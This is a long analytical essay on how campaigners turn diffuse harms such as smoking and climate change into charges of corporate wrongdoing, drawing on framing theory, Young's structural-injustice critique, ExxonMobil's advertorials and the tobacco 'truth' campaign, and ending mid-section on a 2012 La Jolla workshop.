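# How Campaigners Turn Diffuse Harms into Corporate Wrongdoing: Tobacco, Exxon, Big Tech and AI Developers

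## Diffuse harms and the campaigns that named companies as culprits

Smoking, climate change and the ill effects of social media each result from a combination of millions of purchases and habits, competition between firms, and laws that permit these activities. Campaigners have nonetheless told the public a simpler story, in which particular companies knew their products were harmful and lied about it. Some AI safety advocates now make similar accusations against AI developers, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build the most capable AI models.

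Tobacco is the oldest of these cases and the easiest to follow. It kills more than 7 million people a year, according to the World Health Organization's fact sheet *Tobacco and nicotine* (2026). People explain those deaths in at least three ways.

### Three accounts of the same deaths

On one view, people who still smoke have chosen to and have accepted the risk, because American cigarette packs have carried a warning since 1966 and millions of people have quit. Many smokers believe this about themselves. In *Older smokers could be the strongest supporters for U.S. government regulation*, a focus group study, one man said, "I can't blame the tobacco companies; it is still me." In another group, a woman said smoking was purely her own decision, and a man replied that she had never had the chance to decide responsibly because she hadn't known what she was smoking.

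An *individual-responsibility frame* blames a harm on consumers' choices. This frame fits tobacco poorly because, according to the WHO fact sheet, nicotine is highly addictive and more than 1.6 million of the people tobacco kills each year are non-smokers who breathed other people's smoke.

A second account is a *structural explanation*: it attributes smoking to incentives, institutions and shared practices rather than one actor's misconduct. An addictive product is legal and cheap, shops display it by the till, advertisers make it attractive, and teenagers see adults using it. *The profound effects of the denormalisation of smoking* (Hanley-Jones, Letcher and Wood, 2019) collects evidence on such influences, including shop displays, the number of tobacco retailers near schools, and smoke-free rules. It cites an English survey of 15-year-olds in which 81% of regular smokers thought that at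 least half their age group smoked, when the true figure was 6% of boys and 7% of girls. News reports often explain the decline of smoking in the same way. Fortune (2026) reports that the share of American adults who smoke fell from 42% in the mid-1960s to 9% in 2025, and credits taxes, price rises, smoking bans, public education and changing manners. None of these causes is misconduct by a company, although some of the public education attacked the tobacco industry.

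Another account blames the companies. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Toll of Tobacco in the U.S.* calls the American death toll, more than 490,000 a year, "the direct result of tobacco companies spending billions" on marketing. Garfield Mahood, a Canadian campaigner, went further in the Non-Smokers' Rights Association's booklet *Tobacco Industry Denormalization* (2004), accusing the industry of lying about addiction, the risks of smoking, its manipulation of nicotine and its marketing to children.

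All these accounts can be true of the same death. They differ on which cause matters most, and so on whether to advise the smoker, raise the tax, or sue the manufacturer.

Smoking deaths are a *diffuse harm*, meaning one that many actors, incentives and rules produce together, with no one actor sufficient to cause it. A cigarette maker cannot cause these deaths unless people buy cigarettes, shops stock them and legislatures allow the sale. Some harms are more diffuse than others. A handful of firms make most American cigarettes, while nearly every part of the economy depends on burning coal, oil and gas. Of the harms that campaigners have blamed on companies, smoking is probably the one best suited to that approach, so lessons from it may not apply to the others.

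### Choosing a culprit is different from inventing guilt

*Villain construction* means deliberately choosing an identifiable culprit for a harm and presenting that culprit to the public. Here the term does not imply criticism of the campaigners, because a culprit they chose for strategic reasons can also be guilty.

Suppose a tax office prosecutes a famous singer because it expects the publicity to frighten other evaders into paying. Even so, the singer may have evaded tax. A conviction would not establish whether the publicity frightened other evaders, or whether the loophole the singer used is still open.

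Some campaigners met and planned which companies to target, and records of those plans survive. The records are good evidence of the campaigners' strategy, but they don't show whether the companies lied. People often mistakenly treat the planning as if it cleared the company. Campaigners tend to mistake proof of a company's guilt for proof that the company is the main cause of the harm, or that punishing it will reduce the harm.

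An accusation of this kind raises three separate questions: whether it is true, whether it mobilizes people, and whether the remedy fits the problem. The evidence for its truth is documents, testimony and court findings that show who knew what, when they knew it and what they told the public. Surveys, experiments and data on behaviour are needed to test whether it mobilizes people, since people may act on a false charge or ignore a true one. Even when a charge is true and the public is angry enough to act, the remedy may not reduce the harm. An oil company might pay heavy damages for decades of misleading advertisements while its customers go on buying the same fuel, from it or from a competitor, leaving emissions unchanged.

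### The campaigns in outline

The tobacco campaign came first. In 1988 California's voters approved a cigarette tax that paid for a state anti-smoking programme, and from 1990 the programme ran advertisements attacking the industry. Campaigners came to call this approach *industry denormalization*, which means presenting the tobacco companies, and not only smoking, as abnormal and blameworthy. Mahood's booklet defines it as placing responsibility "on corporate misbehaviour rather than on individual misjudgment". Mahood took care to distinguish it from the older effort to make smoking socially unacceptable, partly because cigarette makers often blurred the two. If denormalization meant disapproval of smoking, the companies could complain that health officials were attacking smokers.

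State attorneys general sued the largest American cigarette makers in the 1990s. Most of those suits ended in the 1998 Master Settlement Agreement, in which the companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion. That same year, Florida began the "truth" campaign, which aimed anti-industry advertising at teenagers and went national in 2000.

The climate campaign took its slogan, "Exxon knew", from journalism. In 2015 InsideClimate News and the Los Angeles Times published separate investigations of what Exxon's scientists had told the company about global warming decades earlier. By May 2021 five states and more than a dozen municipalities had sued oil and gas companies for misleading the public, according to Scientific American's *Exxon Mobil's Messaging Shifted Blame for Warming to Consumers*. The plaintiffs wanted the industry to help pay for floods, wildfires and other disasters.

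Criticism of "Big Tech", a label modeled on "Big Tobacco" and "Big Oil", grew from about 2017. Early critics pointed to Russian propaganda on Facebook during the 2016 US election, and former insiders said that social media companies designed their products to be hard to put down. Harm to children's mental health later became the main charge, especially after Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked internal research in 2021.

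### Companies choose culprits too

The firms in these stories were never silent targets. They had their own candidate for the blame, usually the customer.

The argument that smoking is the smoker's own choice is old. *Tobacco and the invention of quitting*, a history of the idea that smokers need will-power, quotes Terry Sanford, who governed North Carolina in the early 1960s, describing smokers as "consumers by their own free choice". *Tobacco industry use of personal responsibility rhetoric in public relations and litigation* (Friedman, Cheyne and colleagues, 2015) shows that the industry's publicists used "freedom of choice" to mean liberty, while its lawyers used it to blame smokers. In court, the argument was that smokers had exercised their right to smoke, so nobody else was responsible for their cancer.

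A document shows that tobacco lawyers deliberately chose to blame smokers in court. In 1983 or 1984, the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon ran mock trials to prepare for a suit over Rose Cipollone's smoking. The lawyers found that jurors who thought about corporate misconduct tended to favour the smoker, while those who thought about the smoker's own history and decisions tended to favour the company. Risi and Proctor's *Big tobacco focuses on the facts to hide the truth* reprints the lawyers' summary: "the well-prepared plaintiff tries us; we try the plaintiff." The defence cast the smoker as the villain, as campaigners cast the company, with the same indifference to whether the chosen culprit was in fact to blame.

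Risi and Proctor then looked for the strategy in later trials, analyzing 318 closing arguments from 159 Florida cases between 2008 and 2016, with more than 10 million words from each side. They scored each term from 0 (used only by the companies' lawyers) to 1 (used only by the smokers' lawyers). "Customer" scored 0.94. The companies' lawyers talked about "smokers", a word that doesn't imply a seller. "Killed" scored 0.85 and "passed away" 0.17. The two sides also used pronouns differently. If one closing is chosen at random from each side, there is a 96% chance that the smoker's lawyer said "they", usually meaning the companies, more often.

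The oddest result is that smokers' lawyers used the phrase "free choice" 450 times and company lawyers only 32 times, because the industry had conceded in an internal 1980 document that nobody could defend smoking as a free choice if the smoker was addicted. Company lawyers talked about "decisions" instead, and called husbands, daughters and sisters to testify that they had begged the smoker to stop. They granted that nicotine is addictive in general but disputed whether the particular smoker had been addicted. They argued that anyone who quit had obviously been able to, and that anyone who kept smoking hadn't wanted to quit enough.

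Arguments about individual choice and responsibility also appear outside courtrooms and in industries other than tobacco. *Tobacco industry messaging around harm*, a study of press releases and annual reports from 2011 to 2021, finds Philip Morris International and British American Tobacco still stressing consumer choice, now to promote newer nicotine products. *Corporate practices and health* recounts how car makers resisted safety regulation for years by arguing that the driver was the problem.

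### How ExxonMobil wrote about consumers

The most detailed study of this habit outside tobacco is *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (Supran and Oreskes, 2021), by two historians of science then at Harvard. It compares what the company told the public about climate change with what its staff wrote elsewhere. The study used 180 documents: 32 internal papers from 1977 to 2002, 72 peer-reviewed articles with company authors, and 76 "advertorials", paid advertisements in the form of opinion pieces, which ran in The New York Times between 1972 and 2009. The documents came from Exxon, Mobil and ExxonMobil, the company formed by their merger in 1999. Software counted every word and short phrase and flagged those that appeared far more often in one group of documents than another, after allowing for length. A second program grouped words that tend to occur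 together into topics. Supran and Oreskes then read the advertorials to see what arguments the flagged terms were used to make.

Some term counts differ greatly between the internal papers and the advertorials. The internal papers are about twice as long in total, so equal counts would mean that the advertorials used a term at about twice the rate.

| Term | Advertorials (34,141 words) | Internal papers (69,802 words) |
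|---|---|---|
| consumers | 21 | 0 |
| demand | 40 | 21 |
| energy efficiency | 30 | 1 |
| fossil fuel | 9 | 144 |
| fossil fuel combustion | 1 | 48 |

The internal papers attribute the buildup of carbon dioxide to people burning fossil fuels. The advertorials attribute rising emissions to the world's growing need for energy, which they present the company as there "to meet". That phrase appears 65 times in the advertorials and twice in the internal papers. A 2007 advertorial offered readers "simple steps to consider" for reducing emissions, such as getting better gas mileage and using an online calculator for their home's emissions. Supran and Oreskes conclude that the company presented itself as a passive supplier and shifted responsibility onto its customers, much as cigarette makers had.

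The numbers are weaker evidence than the table suggests at first. Even in a company with nothing to hide, scientists writing memos about atmospheric chemistry will say "combustion", and publicists addressing newspaper readers will say "consumers". The internal papers also stop in 2002, so nobody can compare what staff wrote privately in 2007 with what the company published that year. And the row for "fossil fuel" counts only the singular. The plural, "fossil fuels", appears 24 times in the advertorials, a higher rate than in the company's scientific articles, though often in statements that society would go on needing them.

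Comparing advertorials with each other avoids the first difficulty because they are the same kind of text. Mobil's advertorials before the merger used "demand" 8 times, while ExxonMobil's afterwards used it 32 times in only slightly more text. Uses of "risk" or "risks" rose from 3 to 46. The message does seem to have changed, from disputing the science to describing climate change as a risk that comes with meeting people's needs. Supran and Oreskes grant that consumer demand is a valid part of the problem. They argue that the deception lay in what the company kept stressing and what it left out, and don't claim that the message was false.

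ExxonMobil rejected the study. Casey Norton, a spokesperson, called it "clearly part of a litigation strategy" and told reporters that Oreskes was on retainer with Sher Edling, a law firm acting for many of the governments suing oil companies, and had not disclosed it. Norton added that the Rockefeller Family Fund, which had helped pay for the research, was also helping to finance climate lawsuits. The researchers answered, in a statement that Scientific American printed, that Sher Edling had neither funded nor reviewed any of their work. Readers could reasonably want to know about the retainer, but Norton's objection is to the researchers' motives, which don't change the words in the advertorials.

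Other oil companies have also shifted responsibility to consumers. BP popularized the personal "carbon footprint" between 2004 and 2006 through an advertising campaign that cost more than $100 million a year. In 2018 a lawyer for Chevron, defending five oil companies against Californian cities, told the court that energy use, not oil production, drove emissions: "It's the way people are living their lives." The judge dismissed the case and asked whether it would be fair to blame "those who supplied what we demanded."

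Darren Woods, ExxonMobil's chief executive, has since told an interviewer that the world waited too long to act on climate mainly because consumers won't pay for carbon reduction. Oreskes called this "flat-out false" in Scientific American's *The Gas Industry Is Gaslighting the Public about Climate Change*, and cited a survey in which 69% of respondents said they would give at least 1% of their income to fight climate change. People who say they would pay may not do so, so the survey doesn't refute Woods as conclusively as Oreskes suggests. Still, it makes it hard to blame the delay on consumers alone, particularly when the company had spent years telling them that the science was uncertain.

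## Why movements look for a culprit: the theory and its critics

Sociologists who study protest argue that campaigners often blame companies rather than customers, laws or markets because people rarely organize against an abstraction.

### Gamson's argument for an adversary

The sociologist William Gamson gave the best-known version of the theory in *Talking Politics* (1992), a study of how working Americans talked about four public issues, including nuclear power. He wanted to explain why people with good reason to protest usually don't, a familiar disappointment for activists. He thought beliefs were only part of the explanation, since protest takes time, can be risky and often depends on having friends who are already involved. But he thought the beliefs that support collective action have three components, which he called injustice, agency and identity.

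Injustice here means moral indignation, which is both an emotion and a judgment that something is unfair. Agency is the belief that people can change the situation by acting together. Identity is a sense of who "we" are, typically in contrast to a "they" with different interests or values.

A movement's need for a culprit follows from its sense of injustice and its identity. People who lose a house to a flood may grieve, but they don't feel wronged unless someone neglected the dam. An *injustice frame*, Gamson's term for an account of a harm that arouses moral anger, therefore has to name human actors who share the blame, though they need not be the main cause. A movement's "we" also needs a "they", because otherwise there is nobody whose conduct it can demand to change. Gamson gives hunger, disease, poverty and war as examples of targets likely to stay abstract because the movement has no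 adversary.

Gamson also warned that organizers who want a concrete target may pick an easy one and direct people's anger at it while the cause of the harm continues. He advised them to choose targets with real influence over the larger forces involved. By that test, a cigarette manufacturer is a better target than the corner shop that sells its cigarettes.

Activists have to do more than assign blame. In their research review *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, Benford and Snow (2000) describe three tasks that activists must carry out. Diagnostic framing identifies the problem and who or what is to blame, prognostic framing proposes a remedy, and motivational framing gives people a reason to take part.

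The tasks interfere with each other. Some research suggests that a diagnosis narrows the remedies that seem reasonable. If the problem with smoking is that companies lied, suing them is the obvious response, and a higher cigarette tax, which smokers pay, seems irrelevant even if it would save more lives. American campaigners against nuclear weapons in the 1980s had trouble with motivation. They found that the more they stressed how grave and urgent the danger was, the less they believed they could do anything about it, so they resorted to appeals to duty. Peace groups also disagreed about whether to blame moral decline, runaway technology, the defense industry, capitalism, or one or both superpowers, much as AI safety advocates now disagree about whether to blame AI developers.

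A diagnosis doesn't have to be true to work. Benford and Snow argue that people must be able to point to evidence for it in the world, but that only some of the audience needs to find that evidence believable. Their example is Heaven's Gate, a sect whose members killed themselves because they believed a spacecraft following a comet would take them to heaven.

### How a by-product becomes a cover-up

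Gamson's theory explains why campaigners want a culprit. The political scientist Deborah Stone described how a problem acquires one in "Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas" (Political Science Quarterly, 1989). She sorted explanations of a harm by whether someone acted on purpose and whether anyone intended the consequences. The table uses her four labels but adds the warming examples.

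| | Unintended consequences | Intended consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **Unguided action** | Accidental: natural cycles warm the climate | Mechanical: consumers go on burning fuel by habit, as advertisers meant them to |
| **Purposeful action** | Inadvertent: people use energy, and warming is a by-product | Intentional: companies conceal a known danger |

"Mechanical" is the least obvious label. It covers cases in which a machine, or a person behaving like one, carries out someone else's will.

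Stone argued that political groups fight to move a problem from one causal category to another because each category implies different duties. Nobody owes compensation for an accident, but victims of intentional harm can demand that the culprit stop, pay or face punishment. She also thought that complex explanations, which trace a harm to a whole system or a long history, do badly in politics because they identify nobody to hold responsible and no obvious place to intervene. Gamson saw the same weakness in abstract targets.

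The statement that warming is a by-product of energy use belongs in the inadvertent category, because billions of people heat their homes and drive to work on purpose but do not intend to warm the climate. To argue instead that companies concealed a known danger, a campaigner has to establish several further facts.

The campaigner must first show that the danger was foreseeable by a certain date, which can be done with the published science of the time. The next step is to show that a particular company did foresee it. That takes internal papers with names and dates, and some sign that they reached the people who made decisions. To show concealment, the campaigner also needs public statements that the company had reason to think false or misleading when it made them. A company that says nothing about findings anyone can read in a scientific journal has concealed much less than one that pays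 for advertisements disputing them. Finally, to blame the company for warming as well as for lying, the campaigner must show that governments would have acted sooner or customers would have bought less fuel had they known the truth. This is the hardest fact to establish, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the company had been honest.

As campaigners turn climate change into a case of corporate wrongdoing, the harm they describe shifts from a warmer planet to a deceived public. A company may have intended to deceive the public without intending to warm the planet, so the warming can still be a by-product even when a cover-up is proven.

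The textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* blurs this distinction. It puts cigarette manufacturers, and companies that chose profits over controlling pollution, in the intentional category because they knowingly caused harm. But knowing that a harm will follow is different from wanting it. A cigarette maker would presumably prefer its customers to live longer, since they would buy more cigarettes. Knowingly causing harm may be enough to deserve blame, but the company's motive is to sell its product, as it is for every competitor, and this matters when choosing a remedy.

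News outlets also tell these stories, and they don't all choose the same villain. Otmakhova and Frermann (2025), in *Narrative Media Framing in Political Discourse*, coded the heroes, villains and victims in 100 American news articles about climate change from 2017 to 2019. One article cast environmental activists as villains and scientists who doubted the danger as heroes. Right-leaning outlets cast scientists as heroes more often than other outlets did, often by quoting fake experts against climate action.

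### Young's objection

The philosopher Iris Marion Young thought that blame suits wrongdoers but misdescribes harms that arise from ordinary participation in a system. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young 2005) explains this using sweatshops. The department store chain J.C. Penney bought from more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. Its orders in the Philippines went through an American importer, a Filipino exporter and a Filipino contractor before reaching the factories, and some of the work then went to people sewing at home. The workers' wages were often less than 6% of the retail price. A factory owner at the end of such a chain can say, often truthfully, that raising wages would mean losing the order to a competitor.

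Young calls this structural injustice. It exists when many people and institutions, each pursuing their own aims within accepted rules, together put large groups under threat of domination or deprivation. The usual approach, which she calls the liability model, assigns responsibility to whoever caused the harm voluntarily and with adequate knowledge. It works well for the hired thug who beats a union organizer, or the manager who breaks labor law.

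In Young's view, liability works badly for the system as a whole. Singling out the guilty implicitly excuses everyone else. Liability also treats a wrong as a departure from acceptable normal conditions, when those conditions (cheap clothes, fast seasons, mass unemployment near the factories) may themselves be unjust. And liability mostly applies to finished events, such as a robbery or an oil spill, while sweatshops go on causing harm, and if one factory closes, two more are likely to open elsewhere.

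Young proposes a *social connection model* for such cases instead of liability. Under it, everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust structure shares responsibility for changing it, and they can meet that responsibility only by acting together. This responsibility concerns what they should do next and doesn't imply guilt. Applied to oil, the model would direct attention to fuel taxes, electricity grids and the layout of cities, and drivers, voters and legislators would be among those who share responsibility for change.

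Young also had a practical worry. People who are blamed get defensive and look for someone else to blame, and where the injustice is structural they can always find someone, because other people are responsible too. Chevron's lawyer did this in court by pointing to the way people live. Young's diagnosis is less helpful for understanding what would have worked better on Chevron, which had a great deal of money at stake whether or not anyone blamed it.

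*On the problem of normative sociology* argues more bluntly that the political left is good at spotting real problems but often blames the wrong causes, and so proposes remedies that fail. The philosopher Robert Nozick coined "normative sociology" as a joke, for the study of what the causes of problems ought to be. One reason for the error, according to the essay, is that people favor causes somebody could do something about. The essay relies on its author's long experience of listening to people criticize social problems, so it can't show how common the error is, but the temptation is easy to recognize. The philosopher Joel Feinberg noticed that when several things contribute to a harm, people tend to blame whoever was most at fault. A company that lied is therefore likely to seem a bigger cause than it was.

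### The devil shift

Campaigners can choose the right opponent and still misjudge it. The *devil shift* is political scientists' term for the tendency of political opponents to overrate each other's malice and power. Paul Sabatier and colleagues introduced the idea in 1987 in a study of disputes over building and land use around Lake Tahoe, on the border of California and Nevada. They suggested that it happens because people remember defeats more vividly than victories, which makes the other side seem always to be winning, and because people find it hard to think well of themselves and their opponents at once. The study found that people at Lake Tahoe were too quick to doubt their opponents' motives and reasonableness, but the evidence that they overrated their opponents' power was mixed.

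Fischer, Ingold and colleagues (2015), in *Dealing with bad guys*, looked for the same pattern in Switzerland, where politics is unusually consensual. They interviewed representatives of 212 participants in nine major policy decisions and found 142 who belonged to rival coalitions. In seven of the nine decisions, participants overrated how far their opponents disagreed with them, by an average of 21 to 40 percentage points depending on the decision. During a pension reform, for instance, left-wing groups rated their disagreement with the Radical Democratic Party at 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it was 0.45 when measured by comparing how satisfied each side was with the outcome. Participants did not, on average, overrate their opponents' power, and in three decisions they underrated it.

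The disagreement figures probably exaggerate the effect. Fischer and colleagues measured perceived disagreement by asking groups whether another group's views converged with or diverged from their own. They had already used the answers to sort the groups into coalitions, so opponents were almost bound to score high. The satisfaction measure, by contrast, could reach 1 only if two groups gave opposite extreme answers on every issue. The study also uses "evil" to mean only disagreement, so it doesn't show that people wrongly suspect their opponents of lying, the suspicion that matters most for tobacco and oil.

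Another of their results bears more directly on campaigns against large companies. Interest groups, parties and powerful participants were misjudged more than government bodies and weak participants. A big, visible opponent attracts more exaggeration. The exaggeration may also be useful, since a frightening enemy helps hold a coalition together, so its leaders have little reason to correct it. But it makes later negotiations harder, because the coalition doesn't know what the other side would accept.

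Contact between opponents may not reduce the devil shift. Nilsson, Sandström and Nohrstedt (2020), in *Beliefs, social identity, and the view of opponents in Swedish carnivore management*, surveyed members of the regional committees that bring together rival interests in disputes over wolves, bears and other large predators. The devil shift was stronger between coalitions defined by shared beliefs than between those defined by shared identity, and serving on the committees from 2013 to 2017 did not weaken it. At Lake Tahoe, however, a follow-up found that fewer people showed the devil shift after the two sides negotiated a new plan in 1987.

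Hostility can also change how someone reads the motives behind a company memo. The devil shift affects both sides, so executives are likely to misjudge campaigners as well.

### Power, knowledge and degrees of responsibility

Some contributors to a diffuse harm have more control and knowledge than others, which is an obvious reply to critics who spread responsibility across millions of people. A smoker and a cigarette company both contribute to the smoker's death, but the company can change the cigarette, and for a long time it knew far more about what was in it than the smoker did.

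Young accepts much of this. She calls blame "indispensable" to law and morality, and presents her model as a complement to liability. She also says that sharing responsibility doesn't mean sharing it equally, and that power to influence the process is an important reason some have more. The full version of her article, *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2006), ends by sketching how people might work out their own share. Beck (2020), in *Two forms of responsibility*, lists the four considerations she settled on: power, privilege, interest in change, and the collective ability to bring it about. A multinational retailer has more power over a sweatshop than a shopper does and gains more from it, so the retailer has more responsibility.

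In Young's scheme, what a company knew helps to decide whether it was at fault, and so whether it is liable, but isn't one of her four parameters. So she could have no objection to blaming a company for lying about a danger it understood. She would object if campaigners said the lie explained the whole harm, or blamed a company merely for being large and well placed in a harmful system. She says that retail executives "rightly become indignant" when they hear activists blaming them for sweatshop conditions.

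That last remark is hard to defend where the executives have used their power to keep the system as it is. Beck points out that Young's considerations can conflict, because those with the most power over a structure often have the least interest in changing it, as with fossil fuel exporters and their lobbyists. He also rejects her separation of responsibility from blame. Drawing on Hannah Arendt, he suggests that people who could act on a shared responsibility but refuse may deserve blame. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* (2014) similarly argues that her model plays down the culpability of American voters who re-elected George W. Bush during the Iraq war. Beck seems to be right. A company that lobbies against a law that would fix a diffuse harm shares responsibility for fixing the harm and is also a culprit for blocking the law.

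### Is a culprit necessary?

Gamson once claimed that every frame that moves people to collective action is an injustice frame. Benford and Snow found little support for this, and thought that many religious, self-help and identity movements don't need injustice frames. But they did find them in nearly all movements that seek political or economic change, which include most movements that target companies.

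Naming a culprit can be common among movements without being necessary or even useful. Benford (1997), in *An Insider's Critique of the Social Movement Framing Perspective*, complained that he and his colleagues had failed to demonstrate that frames affect mobilization. They tended to start with a successful movement, look at what its activists had said, and credit the success to that. Hardly anyone had studied movements that said similar things and failed.

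Surveys get around part of this difficulty because they include people who stayed at home. *The Role of Blame in Collective Action* (Javeline 2003) used a 1998 survey of 2,026 Russians, taken when employers across the country were months behind with wages. Those who blamed someone specific protested more than those who didn't. This is probably the best direct support for Gamson, with two reservations. People may learn whom to blame by going to protests, in which case the blame is partly a result of protesting. Javeline also counted those who named a specific "problem-solver" along with those who named a culprit, so protest may depend on having someone to direct a demand to, whether or not they are guilty. Russia's trade unions had organized the largest wage protests under slogans that accused nobody, although many marchers brought their own placards calling for the president to resign.

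van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears, in *Toward an integrative social identity model of collective action*, pooled 182 studies of various movements and found that a sense of injustice, identification with a group and belief in the group's power each predicted willingness to act. Injustice counted for more when people felt it as well as recognizing it. Identification was the most reliable predictor. This looks a lot like Gamson's three components, but it can't isolate the effect of a villain, since a typical question about injustice asked whether some other group was treating one's own unfairly. Experiments that add a villain to an otherwise identical message come closer to a test.

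Some movements have also managed with little blame of anyone. Gamson lists disease among his abstractions, yet millions of Americans sent small donations to the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, later the March of Dimes, which paid for the development of Jonas Salk's polio vaccine. Alcoholics Anonymous asks its roughly two million members to examine their own faults, and takes no public position on the companies that sell alcohol. After losing a vote in California in 2008, American campaigners for same-sex marriage shifted much of their advertising from rights to the love and commitment of ordinary couples. They won their first statewide votes in 2012 and won at the Supreme Court in 2015. They had determined opponents, but attacking them was not the main message.

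These cases refute the claim that a culprit is always necessary. They may not help a campaign against a profitable industry, because none of them required a powerful company to give up its main source of income. Benford's complaint also applies to these three examples, because they were picked for their success.

Tobacco itself is a better test. Smoking among American adults fell from 42% in the mid-1960s to about 25% in 1990, the year California began its advertisements against the industry. Health warnings, a ban on broadcast advertising and the first smoke-free laws came before that. Some campaigners were already attacking the companies, but presenting the industry as the villain was not yet official policy anywhere in the country. About 17 of the 33 percentage points by which smoking has fallen since the 1960s came without such a policy.

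## How campaigners chose their targets: plans, meetings and advertisements

Gamson studied movements from outside to work out what they need. Some campaigners also left their own accounts of whom they chose to blame and why, in court testimony, a workshop report and a leaked email. In parts of these accounts, they argue about whether to blame anyone.

### Why the truth campaign wanted rebellious teenagers

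The designers of the truth campaign started with an audience and chose a villain to suit it. The American Legacy Foundation, a charity created under the Master Settlement Agreement, ran the national version. Its first president, Cheryl Healton, explained this approach when she testified for the government in a racketeering case against the cigarette companies (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States' Written Direct Examination of Dr. Cheryl G. Healton*, 2005).

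Healton traced the idea to a panel that Columbia University's school of public health convened from 1995 to 1999 with federal money. Its members included people who marketed products to teenagers, including the head of the research firm Teen Research Unlimited. They mainly recommended building a brand. Teenagers smoked the most heavily advertised cigarettes (in a 2002 survey, 83% of high school smokers usually chose Marlboro, Camel or Newport), so the panel wanted a rival brand that would sell not smoking the way Nike sells shoes. It also suggested using the brand to tell teenagers that adults were manipulating them, had lied to them and were keeping information from them.

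The teenagers most likely to smoke are those who like risk, so a warning about lung cancer can make smoking more appealing to them. The foundation's surveys from 2001 to 2003 measured "sensation seeking", an appetite for novelty and danger. Slides published by the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, show that about 34% of teenagers who had ruled out smoking scored high on it, compared with 48% of those open to smoking and 82% of current smokers. Alex Bogusky, whose agency made the advertisements, thought the usual "say no" approach would only make smoking "more of a rebellious act", according to an encyclopedia article on the *American Legacy Foundation*.

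So the campaign gave teenagers the industry's marketing to rebel against instead. *Truth About Smoking*, an article by Cartwright, a member of the foundation's staff, describes this as replacing one rebellion with another. The instruction in the strategy slides was to "Direct teens to rebel at the tobacco industry". Another instruction was never to condemn smokers. That was probably wise, since many viewers smoked or had friends who did, and blaming the industry let the campaign attack smoking without insulting them.

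This is a clear example of villain construction. Marketers chose the tobacco industry partly because some fourteen-year-olds would enjoy being angry at it. The industry's conduct also gave them good material. Healton pointed out that the panel was meeting in the years when the industry still denied to Congress that nicotine was addictive.

The foundation ran the advertisements on channels such as MTV, where adults would miss them, and filled some with toilet humor. Healton told the judge that, "by design", most people in the courtroom had probably never seen one.

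Healton also said the foundation considered starting the campaign in randomly chosen regions, so that researchers could compare teenagers who saw the advertisements with teenagers who didn't. Healton, a public health researcher, leaned toward doing so. But early results from Florida looked so good that the foundation thought it unethical to withhold the campaign from anyone. It launched the campaign nationally in February 2000 without a control group, which still makes the campaign hard to evaluate.

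### "Shredder", "Hypnosis" and the ban on vilification

In "Shredder", a truck tows a large wood chipper, the "Shredder 2000", to the New York headquarters of Philip Morris, which a caption identifies only as "a major tobacco company". Two young people with megaphones try to sell the machine to the staff inside. They feed it a 1981 research report containing the sentence "Today's teenager is tomorrow's potential regular customer", then a report on the smoking patterns of sixth graders, then a filing cabinet, a briefcase and a computer. A voice adds that the machine comes in regular and king-size.

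"Hypnosis" is more personal. Three young people drive a van around at night, asking strangers where the tobacco executives live. When they reach a street of very large houses, they play a soothing recorded voice through loudspeakers on the roof. The voice says, "Selling a product that kills people makes me uncomfortable," followed by a resolution to look for a new job tomorrow.

The cigarette companies paid for the foundation's advertising through a public education fund. Under the settlement, they put in $250 million in 1999 and $300 million a year for the next four years. But the settlement barred the foundation from using its advertising for "any personal attack on, or vilification of" any person or company, individually or collectively. It defined neither term. The ban applied only to the foundation, not to Florida's own campaign. According to Healton, the foundation took extra care to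 substantiate its facts, partly because it expected the industry to sue from the first day.

Lorillard, which made Newport cigarettes, accused the foundation of breaking the ban. The foundation asked a Delaware court to declare that it hadn't, and Lorillard counterclaimed. Much of the case was about what "vilification" meant. Lorillard argued that it covered any expression that disparaged a company or lowered its standing, which would rule out nearly every advertisement criticizing the industry. The foundation argued that a statement also had to be false or unfair to count as vilification.

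The trial judge ruled for the foundation, relying on how lawyers and judges had used "vilify" since the 1830s rather than on dictionaries. He also thought that a phrase like "Big Tobacco" was too vague to count as a personal attack on any particular company. On appeal in 2006, the Delaware Supreme Court rejected much of this reasoning but still ruled for the foundation. It thought the judge should have used dictionaries, and that the advertisements did refer to tobacco companies, in one case to Lorillard by name. Working from the dictionary entries that Lorillard had cited, the court concluded that vilification means a denouncement that is "both unfounded and abusive or slanderous", and that the advertisements did not meet this definition.

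In its reasoning about tone, the court described the young people as "usually expressly friendly or helpful". That takes their sarcasm too literally, given that they drove a loudspeaker van past a stranger's house at night. The court's reasoning about facts was stronger, because Lorillard did not dispute that the reports in "Shredder" existed, that tobacco killed more than a thousand Americans a day, or that its executives were well paid.

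The ruling therefore allowed campaigners to pick an industry as their villain and mock it on national television with its own money. This did not count as vilification as long as the charges were well founded. But because the court was interpreting a contract, it had no reason to decide whether everything the campaign told teenagers about the industry was accurate.

The foundation did worse over its website, where visitors could fill in the blanks in a form letter to tobacco company employees. The letter began "Dear Mr. Big Tobacco Executive" and ended by asking the Lord to have mercy on the recipient's "pathetic" followed by a blank. The foundation warned visitors not to be profane or harassing, but some ignored the warning, and employees at Lorillard and other companies received many malevolent messages. The trial judge found that these emails were personal attacks on individual employees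 but awarded Lorillard nothing, because the company had blocked the emails with a filter costing less than $1,000 and the foundation had removed the feature. The Supreme Court let that decision stand.

The foundation's board approved each advertisement, but the emails came from members of the public who had been moved by the campaign's message. Campaigners who make people angry at a company can't control what those people then write.

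Exposing companies has since become standard practice in tobacco control. *Advocacy counterstrategies to tobacco industry interference in policymaking*, a review of published research, found that revealing the industry's conduct and false claims was the most common way advocates resisted its lobbying. This strategy appeared in 22 of the papers reviewed (73%). In Costa Rica, for instance, advocates held a press conference to denounce a health minister's private meeting with the industry.

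### The La Jolla workshop

In June 2012 about two dozen scientists, lawyers, historians and public opinion experts met for two days in La Jolla, California, to discuss what climate campaigners could learn from tobacco. The organizers were the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, and the Climate Accountability Institute, a small research organization. Naomi Oreskes, who later co-wrote the study of ExxonMobil's advertorials, helped conceive the meeting. Several guests had fought the tobacco industry. Sharon Eubanks had prosecuted the government's racketeering case, Roberta Walburn had sued Philip Morris on behalf of Minnesota, and Stanton Glantz directed the online library of tobacco documents.

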